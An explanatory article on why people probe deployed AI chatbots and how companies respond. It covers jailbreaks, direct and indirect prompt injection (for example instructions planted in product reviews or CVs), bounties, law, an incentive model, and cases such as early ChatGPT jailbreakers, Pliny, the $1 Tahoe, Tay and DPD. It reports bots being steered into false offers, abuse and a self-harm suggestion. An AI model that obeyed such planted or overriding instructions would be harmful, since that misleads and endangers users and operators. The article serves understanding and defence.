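# Why people probe deployed AI systems for weaknesses, and how companies respond

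## What probing is, and what a prober stands to gain or lose

Probing means deliberately trying to make a deployed AI system, one already open to customers or the public, do something its operator did not intend. The operator is the company that puts an AI model into a product, and it may differ from the developer, the company that trained the model. For example, a retailer can rent a model from a firm such as OpenAI and put its own name on the chat window. Probing became a popular pastime in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and people needed no skill beyond writing a sentence to attack a computer system. The term covers every motive, from idle curiosity to spying for a state, so an act of probing may or may not be wrong.

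### How a shop's chatbot works

A shop that sells garden tools might rent a general model for its website's chatbot. The model can explain tax law as well as recommend a spade, so the shop narrows it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator (here, the shop) that customers usually do not see. The prompt might tell the model to be polite, answer questions about garden tools, avoid other subjects and never offer a discount.

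When a customer asks whether a spade comes in a smaller size, the shop's software joins the system prompt (the shop's instructions to the model) and the question into one text and sends it to the model. The model builds its reply one fragment, or token, at a time, each time predicting what is likely to come next given everything before it. Because the shop's instructions and the customer's words reach the model in the same form, it may well follow something the customer types that reads like an instruction. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many of the weaknesses of language-model products to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

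Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, which programmers learned to prevent. An attacker types database commands into a web form that expects, say, a surname, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so that it can never run the surname as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such fix because they only ever predict the next token and have no internal distinction between "data" and "instructions". He thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully fixed.

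AI developers do try to rank the instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that gives different levels of authority to instructions from OpenAI, operators (whom OpenAI calls developers) and users. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow those with more authority. That should make the garden shop's chatbot more likely to refuse a discount, but this is a learned tendency and can fail. David C advises relying more on ordinary code that limits what the system can do. For example, the shop could have its checkout software set the price, regardless of what the chatbot had promised.

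### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce something its safety rules forbid, such as directions for making a weapon. The developer usually sets those rules. Other people may be harmed if the user acts on the output, but a user who only wanted to see whether the jailbreak would work may do no more than embarrass the developer. A universal jailbreak works across a set of forbidden questions, which makes it a much bigger find than one that works on a single question.

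Prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions and that overrides those of its operator or user. In direct prompt injection, the user writes the text. For example, a customer who talks the garden shop's chatbot into a discount overrides the shop's instructions, and the shop bears the loss, but the customer hasn't broken a safety rule. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The two do overlap, because one message can override a system prompt and defeat a safety rule at once. NIST's example of a prompt injection is a message that does both.

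Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, who hides instructions in content the model reads during a task, such as a web page, email or document. Suppose the garden shop's chatbot reads product reviews before it recommends anything. A spade manufacturer could plant a review containing a sentence meant for the model, not for shoppers. A customer who then asks for advice has done nothing unusual but comes away with a worse spade. NIST observes that in many cases indirect injection harms the user. In David C's example, a job applicant hides text in a CV, and the user is a recruiter who has asked a model to score the candidates.

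Attacks can do more harm when the target is an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as browsing, buying or sending messages as well as answering questions. An attacker who could make a chatbot give bad advice might make an agent forward the user's private email. David C suggests judging the danger by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use.

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials to run AI models at the account owner's expense.

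### Permission, reporting and the law

Red teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses so that someone can fix them. Red teamers may use the same techniques as criminals, but they differ in what they do with the results. Companies red-team their own products, and many also invite outsiders through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay people who report flaws that meet published rules. Those rules can be narrow. When OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems, it excluded jailbreaks and required that an attack hijacking a user's agent work at least half the time.

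Someone who finds a flaw also has to decide whom to tell and when. Coordinated disclosure means reporting the flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. A safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow its stated rules.

Researchers want that promise partly because of the U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As written in the U.S. Code, the Act forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. It also forbids damaging computers without authorization, according to *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018). *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that the Act has no exemption for research.

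It is doubtful how far the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to what people type into a chatbot. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who already have access to a computer do not break this law merely by using that access for a purpose the owner dislikes. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it a stretch to treat coaxing blocked output from a model as hacking, because the user has not spoofed a password or bypassed a restriction in code. In a 2022 policy, the Department of Justice also told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research.

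A prober can still lose an account or face a civil suit, since claims such as breach of contract have begun to replace those that *Van Buren* limited. The existing protections are for security research, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that people who test AI systems in good faith for other reasons have no clear safe harbor in law. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, tried to address this in January 2026 with a standard promise for companies to adopt, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). The promise protects researchers only from the companies that adopt it.

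### Why people do it

Eight motives recur in the cases:

- Curiosity. The prober wants to know what the system will do, and finding out is the reward.
- Attention, because a screenshot of a company's chatbot misbehaving can travel a long way.
- Savings, when a customer tries for a price the operator never meant to offer.
- Commercial advantage, as with the spade manufacturer's review. The prober wants an AI system to favour one product, paper or job application over its rivals.
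- Crime.
- Espionage, in which hackers working for a state turn a commercial model against their targets.
- Prize or bounty money, which comes from the company itself or from the organizer of a contest.
- Concern about harm. Some probers expect a flaw to hurt people unless somebody demonstrates it first.

Few people have only one of these. A researcher may sincerely want a flaw fixed and also want the credit for finding it.

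### A simple incentive test

The test that follows is this text's own aid for comparing the cases, not a finding from the literature. Probing pays when

*pV* > *c* + *qL*

*p* is the chance of success, *V* is what success is worth to the prober, *c* is the time and access an attempt takes, *q* is the chance of a penalty, and *L* is the size of that penalty. Nobody does this calculation before typing into a chat window, and there is no obvious way to put a number on the value of a state secret or a good joke. The test is useful because it shows which of these quantities a company's response changes.

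In an invented example, a customer of the garden shop spends an evening trying to get a $40 voucher out of the chatbot, with a 10 percent chance of success, so *pV* is $4. The customer values the evening at $2. There is also a 5 percent chance that the shop notices and closes the account, in which case the customer loses $20 of loyalty points, so *qL* is $1. The expected gain of $4 exceeds the total expected cost of $3, so probing is worthwhile, but only by $1.

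If each message to a chatbot has a 0.5 percent chance of working and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of twenty messages works is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10 percent. A patient prober will therefore probably succeed eventually, even against a system that withstands 199 out of 200 attempts.

The inequality does not include other people's losses. The spade manufacturer does not count the customer's bad purchase or the shop's lost reputation when deciding whether to plant the review. Unless the prober has a conscience, such losses affect the decision only when somebody imposes a penalty.

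Companies can work on any of the terms. NIST's list of defences includes training, query limits, monitoring, bans and identity checks, and these fit the test alongside the commercial and legal responses:

| What the company does | Which term changes |
|---|---|
| Trains the model to resist, or filters what goes in and out | *p* falls |
| Shuts the chatbot down | *p* falls to zero, and honest customers lose the service too |
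| Refuses to honour what the chatbot offered | *V* falls for a bargain hunter, much less for someone who wanted a screenshot |
| Caps the number of messages | *c* rises, because the prober needs new accounts to go on |
| Monitors and logs use | *q* rises |
| Checks identities | *c* and *q* rise, and so does *L*, since a banned user cannot easily return |
| Bans accounts or sues | *L* rises, and *q* too once the company is known to do it |
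| Offers a safe harbor | *q* falls for people who test in good faith |
| Sets disclosure rules | *V* arrives later for people who want to publish |
| Pays a bounty or holds a contest | A new payoff appears, for reporting |

The table doesn't show one advantage of monitoring. An attacker will probably need several failed attempts to refine an attack, as David C notes. A company that logs these failures may catch the attack early, so making more attempts raises both *p* and *q*.

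Unlike the other responses, a bounty gives the prober a second way to profit from a flaw. Suppose the customer has found a trick that reliably produces the $40 voucher. The customer has already spent the evening, so *c* no longer matters, and *p* is now close to 1. Using the trick is worth $40 less the $1 of expected penalty, or $39. If *B* is the bounty and *r* the chance that the company accepts the report, reporting pays better when *rB* is more than $39. With even odds of acceptance, the bounty has to exceed $78. The same bounty wouldn't tempt a thief for whom the flaw was worth $50,000, while someone who probes out of concern about harm may report it for no money. Bounties also attract people who would never otherwise have looked for flaws, which the company wants as long as they report what they find.

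Hobbyists enjoy the effort itself, so for them *c* can be negative. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed early jailbreakers for *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. Most did it simply for fun, typically spending between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attempt. If the garden shop's customer would have paid $2 for the evening's entertainment, the right-hand side becomes −$2 + $1, and probing is worthwhile even with no chance of getting the voucher. Making the chatbot more resistant will not deter such a person and may make the puzzle more enjoyable. A heavier penalty might deter them, but it would also deter people who would have told the shop what they found.

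## The hobbyists who attacked ChatGPT in its first weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and people soon posted screenshots of it breaking its own rules. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 of these early jailbreakers by video call that December and January, when the activity was too new to have a settled name.

The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking (purposive sampling) and then asked each interviewee to suggest others (snowball sampling). They stopped after 28 interviews because new ones were adding little. The participants included research scientists, a game designer, an artist, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their computers) and a person who did inventory at a weed farm. Their employers included Microsoft and Google.

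The study uses grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from what people tell them instead of testing one they already have. Inie and her co-authors had 1,603 minutes of video, almost an hour per person. They attached short tags such as "curiosity" or "popularity" to more than 2,000 transcript passages that seemed relevant, using 265 different tags. They then grouped the tags into 16 categories and worked out which categories described causes of the activity, ways of going about it, or its consequences. The researchers deliberately give few head counts. In the paper, "most" means more than 14 of the 28 people, "many" means 7 to 13, and "some" means 4 to 6.

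When asked what they called the activity, six participants said prompt engineering, four said red teaming and two said jailbreaking. Others offered alchemy, scrying and spellcasting. The researchers chose LLM (large language model) red teaming. They define it as a manual, non-malicious and collective search for a model's limits by people who often don't know why a given trick works. The name fits several participants only loosely, because they were mainly enjoying themselves rather than trying to get flaws fixed.

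### Why they did it

Inie and colleagues distinguish intrinsic motives, where people do an activity for its own sake, from extrinsic ones, where they do it for its results. Most participants had mainly intrinsic motives and probed in their own time.

Curiosity was one motive. A participant described wondering whether a model would do a particular thing, then losing an hour or two to trial and error in "a sort of a trance state". Some hobbyists were artists trying out a new medium, and *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics* (2026) also treats jailbreaking as a creative practice.

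The fun often came from surprise, and even a failed attempt could be enjoyable. One man who couldn't get the model to write a fight scene asked it to have the two characters sit in the woods and discuss their feelings instead. He found the result more entertaining than the fight would have been.

Many participants were also worried about harm. One feared that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would keep building more powerful systems, believing he knew how to control them. This participant wanted Altman and everyone else to see how quickly a clever opponent could break the safeguards, so he needed an audience, unlike someone who was merely curious.

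The extrinsic motives were professional and social. Some participants worked on a company's red team or did research in a related field, and one thought he had better understand these models quickly if he wanted to keep working on language technology. The man who had described the trance also gave what he called a banal motive: he wanted somebody to hire him to do this. The social reward was credit from other jailbreakers or a large audience. One participant had ChatGPT rewrite a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the post. (Other people later sought the same kind of attention by making companies' chatbots misbehave.)

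The paper separately covers the participants' goals, meaning what they were trying to achieve in a given session. Some played games with an agreed target, such as getting the model to explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips, and one man set these challenges for his friends and family. Others wanted something to share, including a former improvisational comedian who enjoyed making a piece, publishing it and talking to the people who responded. Many also wanted to discover risks, such as leaked passwords, biased or abusive language and plausible falsehoods.

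One of the games was to get ChatGPT to give a recipe for methamphetamine. A company that found this request in its logs would have trouble telling whether the sender was playing or planning to make the drug, so a penalty based on what people type will affect both kinds of users.

### Who gets hurt by a bad answer

Jailbreakers disagreed about which outputs were harmful, and Inie and colleagues drew two distinctions from what they said. One is whether the person prompting was trying to get harmful content. The other is whether the output immediately affects that person or somebody else. Combining the two gives four kinds of case, with examples that participants mentioned:

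| | Affects the person prompting | Affects other people |
|---|---|---|
| Person wanted the harmful content | Drug recipes, ways to evade tax, cheating at homework | Automated hacking, phone scams, bullying |
| Person did not want it | Encouragement to self-harm, false information that the person believes | Reinforced bias, worse service for some groups |

The table helps explain why several participants were not bothered by the rude replies that were getting so much press. Someone who spends twenty messages goading a chatbot into an insult that only they will read has hardly been wronged. The bots on social media were different because people could trick them into insulting strangers. Unwanted output can also hurt the user. One participant was testing a model built to act as a counsellor, and when he described some ordinary problems, it told him he should probably kill himself.

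The effort an attack takes matters less when it extracts private information. The researchers point out that a model that reveals such information after twenty messages is still dangerous, because nobody can predict when it will do so again.

The boundary between the two columns is not firm. A drug recipe goes first to the person who asked for it, but that person may sell the drugs. The argument that nobody else saw the reply is therefore much weaker for instructions than for rudeness. Participants most often said they worried about misinformation, automated hacking and break-ins to systems that take in or produce ordinary language. One agreed that offensive language mattered commercially, for example to a firm that wants a customer service bot, but doubted that it mattered much beyond that. A company may therefore work hard to prevent a screenshot that would embarrass it but injure nobody.

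### What the interviews can't show

This study does not show that jailbreakers are harmless, because Inie and colleagues recruited people who posted their work openly, and a fraudster has good reason not to. They also defined red teaming as non-malicious, so a malicious jailbreaker would have been outside the study's scope. They acknowledge that participants were unlikely to tell them about crimes.

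The participants' motives are self-reported, and concern for humanity is a more flattering motive than wanting followers. The researchers also weren't entirely separate from their subjects, since they invited one of the interviewees to help code the transcripts. The sample was overwhelmingly male. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and only four agreed to talk.

The interviews also predate AI agents. Participants could imagine someone using a model to attack websites around the clock or to control a robot, but the ChatGPT they were playing with could only reply with text. Nanna Inie told Dolan for *LLM red teamers* (2025) that individual attacks go out of date but the general theory had held up well. The theory plausibly still describes how people think about an attack, but it is less certain that it still explains why they attack, because a model that can spend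 money or open someone's email offers rewards that nobody could have gained from a chatbot in 2022.

The study documents non-malicious motives in detail, but a sample of 28 people chosen in this way can't show how common those motives are.

### How common the motives are

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and then questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 28 percent said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused to produce. As reasons, 129 people mentioned exploring the chatbot's limits, 121 entertainment and 120 a specific piece of information. Sixty-five people gave two of these reasons and 38 gave all three.

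The desire for information is far more prominent here than in the interviews, as one would expect from ordinary users who have run into a refusal. One respondent was writing a book and wanted a gory scene. Another believed the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this behaviour and suggest "exploring a new technology" instead. Their definition is so broad that someone who merely rephrased a question after a refusal could count.

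The survey is no better than the interviews at detecting malice. Respondents could choose from three reasons or write in their own. None of the three was a wish to do harm, and people who chose "specific information" could have wanted it for harmful or harmless purposes. The survey does suggest that the shortage of women in the interviews was not just an accident of recruitment, because women made up 42 percent of the regular users surveyed but only 26 percent of those who had tried to get past a refusal.

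Public enthusiasm for jailbreaking seems to have faded. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, covering December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about adopting ChatGPT, a category that includes discussion of jailbreaking, became a smaller share of the total as it turned into an everyday tool. However, people may have kept jailbreaking but stopped posting about it, or moved to more specialised forums.

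At least one motive has become more visible since the interviews. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes social media users who suspect that a belligerent account is run by a language model and try to expose it by overriding its instructions. The paper calls this jailbreaking, although it is closer to prompt injection, and presents it as a kind of peace-building. It is unclear how often this works. The paper's example is a widely shared but unverified screenshot of an account with a Russian flag.

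### What an ordinary attempt looks like

The people in the interviews were unusually keen, and most attempts probably come from less dedicated users. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) assembled 2.2 million conversations with chatbots. Most came from the general public, and others came from a site where people shared their wildest ChatGPT conversations and from red-teaming events at the hacker convention DEF CON. The researchers labelled each conversation using automatic scores for toxic language. They counted it as a successful jailbreak if both the user's words and the model's were toxic, and as an unsuccessful attempt if only the user's were. By this standard, about 5 percent of the conversations were attempts, and a third of those succeeded.

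The researchers then took a sample of 103,981 conversations and compared the users' messages on twelve measures, including length, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. They expressed each difference as Cliff's delta. This is the probability that a message drawn at random from one group scores higher than a message drawn from another, minus the probability that it scores lower:

*δ* = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*)

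A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means that the groups don't overlap at all. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. The biggest difference, 0.20, was in length, between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. If there are no ties, a message from one group would be longer than a message from the other about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. Creo and colleagues conclude that people who attack chatbots write much like everyone else, and that there is no escalating arms race between ordinary users and developers.

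That conclusion depends heavily on the labels. The researchers defined a jailbreak by toxic content "regardless of user intent", so if a user swears at a chatbot and it swears back, that counts as a jailbreak. A polite message that gets instructions for a weapon would probably count as normal conversation. If the more elaborate jailbreaks work by sounding innocent, this method would tend to put them in the wrong group and make the difference look smaller than it is. The method also can't show users' motives.

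In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) give better evidence that jailbreaking took little skill. They asked 92 people from varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks and found that participants often succeeded whether or not they knew much about language models. The same may not be true of later models.

In the one large dataset that covered a long enough period, Creo and colleagues found that the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, while users' messages hardly changed. They attribute the drop to updates to OpenAI's models. In the terms of the incentive test, *p* fell and people kept trying. Hobbyists who enjoy the attempt would behave like this, but so would users who didn't know that anything had changed.

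### Jailbreak Chat and Pliny

Early jailbreakers learned from one another. A participant in the interviews guessed that the core of the scene was at most a dozen people on Twitter, who bounced ideas around in group chats as if doing improv. A professional red teamer told Inie and colleagues that the team had attacked earlier systems with an academic framework, but then started over and did what Twitter users were doing. The scene soon grew, and *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites an earlier count of 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord.

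In early 2023, Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, set up Jailbreak Chat, a website where he collected jailbreaks from Reddit and elsewhere and added his own. In *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (2023), he told the reporter Rachel Metz that getting an answer the model would otherwise refuse felt like unlocking the next level of a game. He also thought a jailbroken ChatGPT imitated Hemingway better. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Metz that he had used a jailbreak to get a basketball prediction, which turned out to be wrong.

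Visitors could submit their own jailbreaks, which the site posted after a brief check, and registered users voted on whether they worked. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), users could change their votes at any time, so the total gave some indication of how well a jailbreak had kept working. The site listed the most popular jailbreaks first. It lasted until 2024.

By then the best-known jailbreaker was someone who called himself Pliny the Prompter. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024, and Pliny had posted a jailbreak for it by 2:29 p.m. He told VentureBeat that he intensely disliked being told he couldn't do something, and that each success felt like a personal victory over the companies' researchers and resources. He also wanted people to see what the models could really do, and he thought that removing their restrictions would make a future conflict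 between humans and sentient AI less likely.

Pliny started a group on the chat platform Discord in 2023 with a few friends from Twitter. They set each other red-teaming games and competed to extract the hidden instructions from customised versions of ChatGPT. He told VentureBeat that the aim was to teach people about jailbreaking and advance research. By the time of the interview, he was earning part of his living from red-teaming contracts. Paid contests later offered hobbyists another way to make money.

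OpenAI's response was mild. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, although it would warn, suspend or ban users who persistently broke its policies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reposted one of Albert's tweets about jailbreaks and called "democratized red teaming" one reason for releasing the models. Pliny said he had received plenty of warnings from AI companies but never a ban. So *qL* was small for a hobbyist who published what he found. In return, the company got free testing, and a public collection of jailbreaks gave its staff a list of things to fix.

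### The quarrel over publishing jailbreaks

Only one interviewee recalled a complaint about making jailbreaks public. Someone had told him that he was turning jailbreaking into a new passion and that they wished he hadn't written about it.

Few people made this complaint, but it has some merit. Anyone who copies a working jailbreak saves the time its inventor spent on it, so *c* falls for every reader, including the few who want to hurt somebody. A site that puts the most popular jailbreaks at the top also raises *p*, because readers can skip the ones that don't work. One user of Jailbreak Chat sent Albert a jailbreak that could get GPT-4 to give detailed instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. If someone followed such instructions, a stranger would suffer the burns, not the person who got credit for publishing the jailbreak.

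Pliny defended open red teaming as the best chance of finding dangerous flaws and patching them before they get out of hand. This has some support. Inie and colleagues report that many of the techniques they saw in interviews stopped working on the most popular models, partly because jailbreakers had been so open about them. But Pliny also claimed that none of his own jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, since a few retries or a change of wording usually made them work again. If that is right, publication helps attackers for longer than its defenders admit. Patching can also make models worse for everyone else, and some participants complained that it left them giving bland, evasive answers.

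Another participant said that people have to hear about prompt injection because, as long as nobody has a fix for it, there are some applications they shouldn't build. One example was a website that generated illustrated stories for children. After he explained an attack on it to some people, they tried it, and the site produced pictures of people having their heads cut off. A developer who knows this can happen may decide not to build such a site, which seems a real benefit.

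This is a good reason to announce that an attack exists and what it can do, but a weaker reason to post text that anyone can paste into a chat window. The participant who wanted to undermine Altman's confidence has a better case for posting the text, since sceptics can dismiss a screenshot as fake but not an attack they have just tried themselves. A private demonstration might have been enough to convince Altman, though.

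Creo and colleagues worry more about academics than hobbyists. They suspect that research may be the only source of new and complex jailbreaks, which ordinary users could then copy faster than developers could respond. Their labels are too crude to establish that hobbyists have reached a limit, but their concern about copying is valid. Publishing a jailbreak does the most damage when readers could not have found it themselves. In 2024 novices could often write a jailbreak unaided, so one more example of a familiar trick probably made little difference. Publishing universal jailbreaks, the kind Jailbreak Chat collected, is harder to excuse. Someone who posts one because it improves an imitation of Hemingway cannot control what other people use it for.

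## The one-dollar Chevrolet and probing for attention

In December 2023 Chris White, a Californian programmer and musician, was shopping for a car and looking at Bolts on the website of the dealership Chevrolet of Watsonville when a chat window labelled "powered by ChatGPT" came up. He told Business Insider (*A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site*, 2023) that he wanted to see how general the chatbot was, so he asked it for Python code, which he thought had the least to do with the dealership. The bot wrote the code, and White posted screenshots on the social network Mastodon, where they got thousands of likes and reposts.

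That was Saturday, December 16. Within hours someone else had copied the screenshots to X, where they went viral. The Deep Dive's *A Car Dealership in California Is Using ChatGPT for Customer Support* reported that another user on Threads presented the bot as a way to get the paid version of ChatGPT without its $20 monthly fee. Other people got the bot to recommend a Ford pickup or explain the Communist Manifesto. According to The Decoder, Colin Fraser haggled the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300, and the bot included a luxury weekend at a resort.

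Chris Bakke, a Silicon Valley executive, announced on X that he had bought a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. His screenshots showed a dealership's chatbot agreeing to that price and calling it a "legally binding offer", a phrase Bakke had supplied. A fully loaded Tahoe cost more than $76,000, according to Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot into ‘selling’ him a Chevy*. Gizmodo's *I’d Buy That for a Dollar* reports that Bakke joked he had added "hacker" and "procurement specialist" to his résumé.

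Bakke never got the car, because the dealership did not honour the price. Reporters assumed it didn't have to, although companies are sometimes responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. Colombia One reported that Bakke's post had over 20 million views, but that figure is unconfirmed, and neither Business Insider nor Gizmodo gave a number that week.

### How Fullpath responded

The dealership's chatbot came from Fullpath, a company that sells marketing and sales software to car dealers. Fullpath had started offering bots based on ChatGPT about six months earlier, and several hundred dealers were using them. That Sunday, Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, received an automatic alert about unusual traffic on a client's website. A few moments later an employee shared a tweet about the prank, and they both recognised the bot as Fullpath's.

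The alert measured how many people visited, not what the bot told them, and it worked because the prank had already drawn a crowd. It would probably have missed a single customer quietly getting odd promises from the bot.

According to The Decoder, the dealership's bot got a new restriction, another user soon evaded it, and the chat then disappeared from the site. About a day after the first posts, The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* found that the bots on other dealers' sites refused any question unrelated to cars. Fullpath also released an update that identified pranksters and banned them automatically.

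General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, contacted The Autopian to say that individual dealers had chosen this tool from an outside supplier. A salesperson at the dealership told Business Insider that staff knew of strange activity on the website but not much more. Fullpath had advertised that installing its chat "takes zero effort", so a dealer may well have had little idea what users could make the bot say.

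Horwitz defended the product, telling Business Insider that the pranksters "were at it for hours" and that the logs contained far more failed attempts than successful ones. The reporter looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the bot had often refused silly requests and kept to the subject of cars.

Fullpath's figures changed during the week. In a statement quoted in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, the company counted more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chat and claimed to have thwarted them all. Then, in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (2023), Horwitz described hundreds of attempts to hack the chat, all of which failed, and 3,000 attempts to make it say silly things, 99 percent of which failed. That would mean about 30 succeeded, which fits the screenshots better. Fullpath didn't specify in either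 account whether an attempt was a single message or a whole conversation.

These numbers come from the vendor itself, and the post containing the 99 percent figure ended by offering dealers a free trial "in honor of the viral traffic". The logs the reporter saw support the claim that most attempts failed, but not the exact percentage.

### Why the public saw mostly successes

People who probe chatbots mainly post their successes, and few post a screenshot of a chatbot declining to discuss anything but cars. The public therefore sees chatbots fail at a rate far above the true one. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases people see are not typical of all cases.

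Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 people each try once to make a dealer's bot misbehave, and 2 percent succeed, giving 20 successes and 980 failures. If half of those who succeeded and one in 98 of those who failed post a screenshot, there are ten posts of each kind. Anyone who read all of them would think the bot misbehaved half the time.

Sharing makes the distortion much worse. If ten posts showing a success average 10,000 views each and ten showing a refusal average 100, the successes account for 100,000 of the 101,000 views. About 99 percent of views are of a bot misbehaving, although it misbehaved in only 2 percent of attempts.

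In general, the odds that a given view shows a success are

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*/*b* × *v*/*w*

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *a* and *b* are the chances that someone posts a success and a failure, and *v* and *w* are the average views each kind of post gets. In the example this is 1/49 × 49 × 100, or 100 to 1. Only *p* depends on how well the bot works. If Fullpath had halved *p* to 1 percent, successes would still have made up 98 percent of views, and the public would hardly have noticed the improvement.

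Journalists are an exception, since they can publish a story whether or not the trick works. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports in its headline that the attempt failed, though a chatbot did suggest that the reporters consider a Land Rover instead. Gizmodo's reporter got another Chevrolet dealer's bot to discuss Harry Potter and write a poem about Chevrolet before the site suspended his access. But these tests came after the story broke, when suppliers had reason to restrict their bots, so they don't show how weak the Watsonville bot was on that Saturday.

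Horwitz's 99 percent figure can mislead in the opposite direction. It averages over everyone who tried, including people with hopeless ideas. Once a successful trick was public, anyone who copied it had a much better chance than 1 percent until Fullpath blocked it. Someone who kept trying also had better odds than they would in a single attempt. Horwitz conceded to Business Insider that anyone who wants a chatbot to do silly tricks can get it to do them.

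### Why a dealer's chatbot is a better target than ChatGPT

Bakke could have asked ChatGPT itself to play a car salesman and sell him a Tahoe for a dollar. It would probably have done so, and nobody would have cared. But the Watsonville bot was on a real dealer's website, so its reply looked like the company's own.

The joke also needs no explanation. Many early jailbreaks interested only people who knew what the model was supposed to refuse, but everybody knows that a new SUV costs more than a dollar. The exchange fits in one screenshot, which appears to prove that it happened. For a short time, doubters could visit the site and try it themselves. Hobbyists had earned recognition mostly from one another, but now they could get it from people with no interest in language models.

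In the incentive test, *V* was the audience and *c* was a few minutes in a chat window open to any visitor. Refusing to honour the sale barely reduced *V*, because Bakke's followers' interest didn't depend on him getting the car. The penalty was also tiny, since Fullpath's update could at worst ban a prankster from the chat. *L* was even negative for one reader of The Autopian, who commented that he would love to be banned because the chat bubble would stop popping up whenever he looked at cars.

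Horwitz insisted that real shoppers don't behave like this. Another reader, who had managed call centres for a decade, replied that pranks were "absolutely normal behavior". Both could be right, since pranks can be rare among a shop's customers and every shop should still expect them.

### Tay and the crowd that taught it

Pranksters had targeted a branded bot as early as March 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds, on Twitter. Tay was supposed to learn about language from the people who talked to it. Within 24 hours, pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had steered it into posting racist and sexist tweets, according to Fortune (2016). Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that it tweeted more than 96,000 times before Microsoft suspended the account.

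Tay gave pranksters two advantages that the Chevrolet bot did not. It posted in public, so they had an audience without sharing screenshots, and it learned from conversations, so what one group taught it could affect what it wrote to everyone else. The Chevrolet bot answered each visitor in a private window, and other people saw a rude or absurd reply only if the visitor shared it. Tay's victims also included bystanders who read its abuse, while the one-dollar Tahoe exchange did not harm the people who read it.

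Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", BBC's *Tay* reported. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised and took Tay off Twitter for the foreseeable future. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one, without explaining what the oversight was. Madhumita Murgia of *The Telegraph* called Tay a public relations disaster and predicted that Microsoft would present it as a well-meaning experiment gone wrong.

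Harvard's *Tay*, an analysis of the episode, suggests that Microsoft invited trouble by presenting the bot as entertainment, which gave the crowd no constructive purpose. Asking people to help advance AI research might have drawn fewer, better-behaved users. This is only a guess, and people who came to wreck the bot might have enjoyed wrecking a serious project even more. But it fits what happened at Watsonville, where people used the bot for whatever they had come for, whether that was buying a car or getting a laugh.

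### A missing parcel and a rude poem

Ashley Beauchamp had a better reason to probe a chatbot. In January 2024, the London musician was trying to trace a parcel through the website of DPD, a delivery company. The chatbot couldn't tell him anything about the parcel, pass him to a human or give him a phone number. He told Sky News that he had been going "round and round in circles" (*DPD customer service chatbot swears and calls company 'worst delivery firm'*, 2024).

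Beauchamp gave up asking about the parcel and asked the bot for a joke. He then got it to swear and to write a poem about a useless chatbot named DPD, which is shut down at the end while customers rejoice (BusinessLIVE, 2024). His January 18 post soon had nearly two million views, according to Digital Trends. DPD disabled the AI part of its chat within a couple of days.

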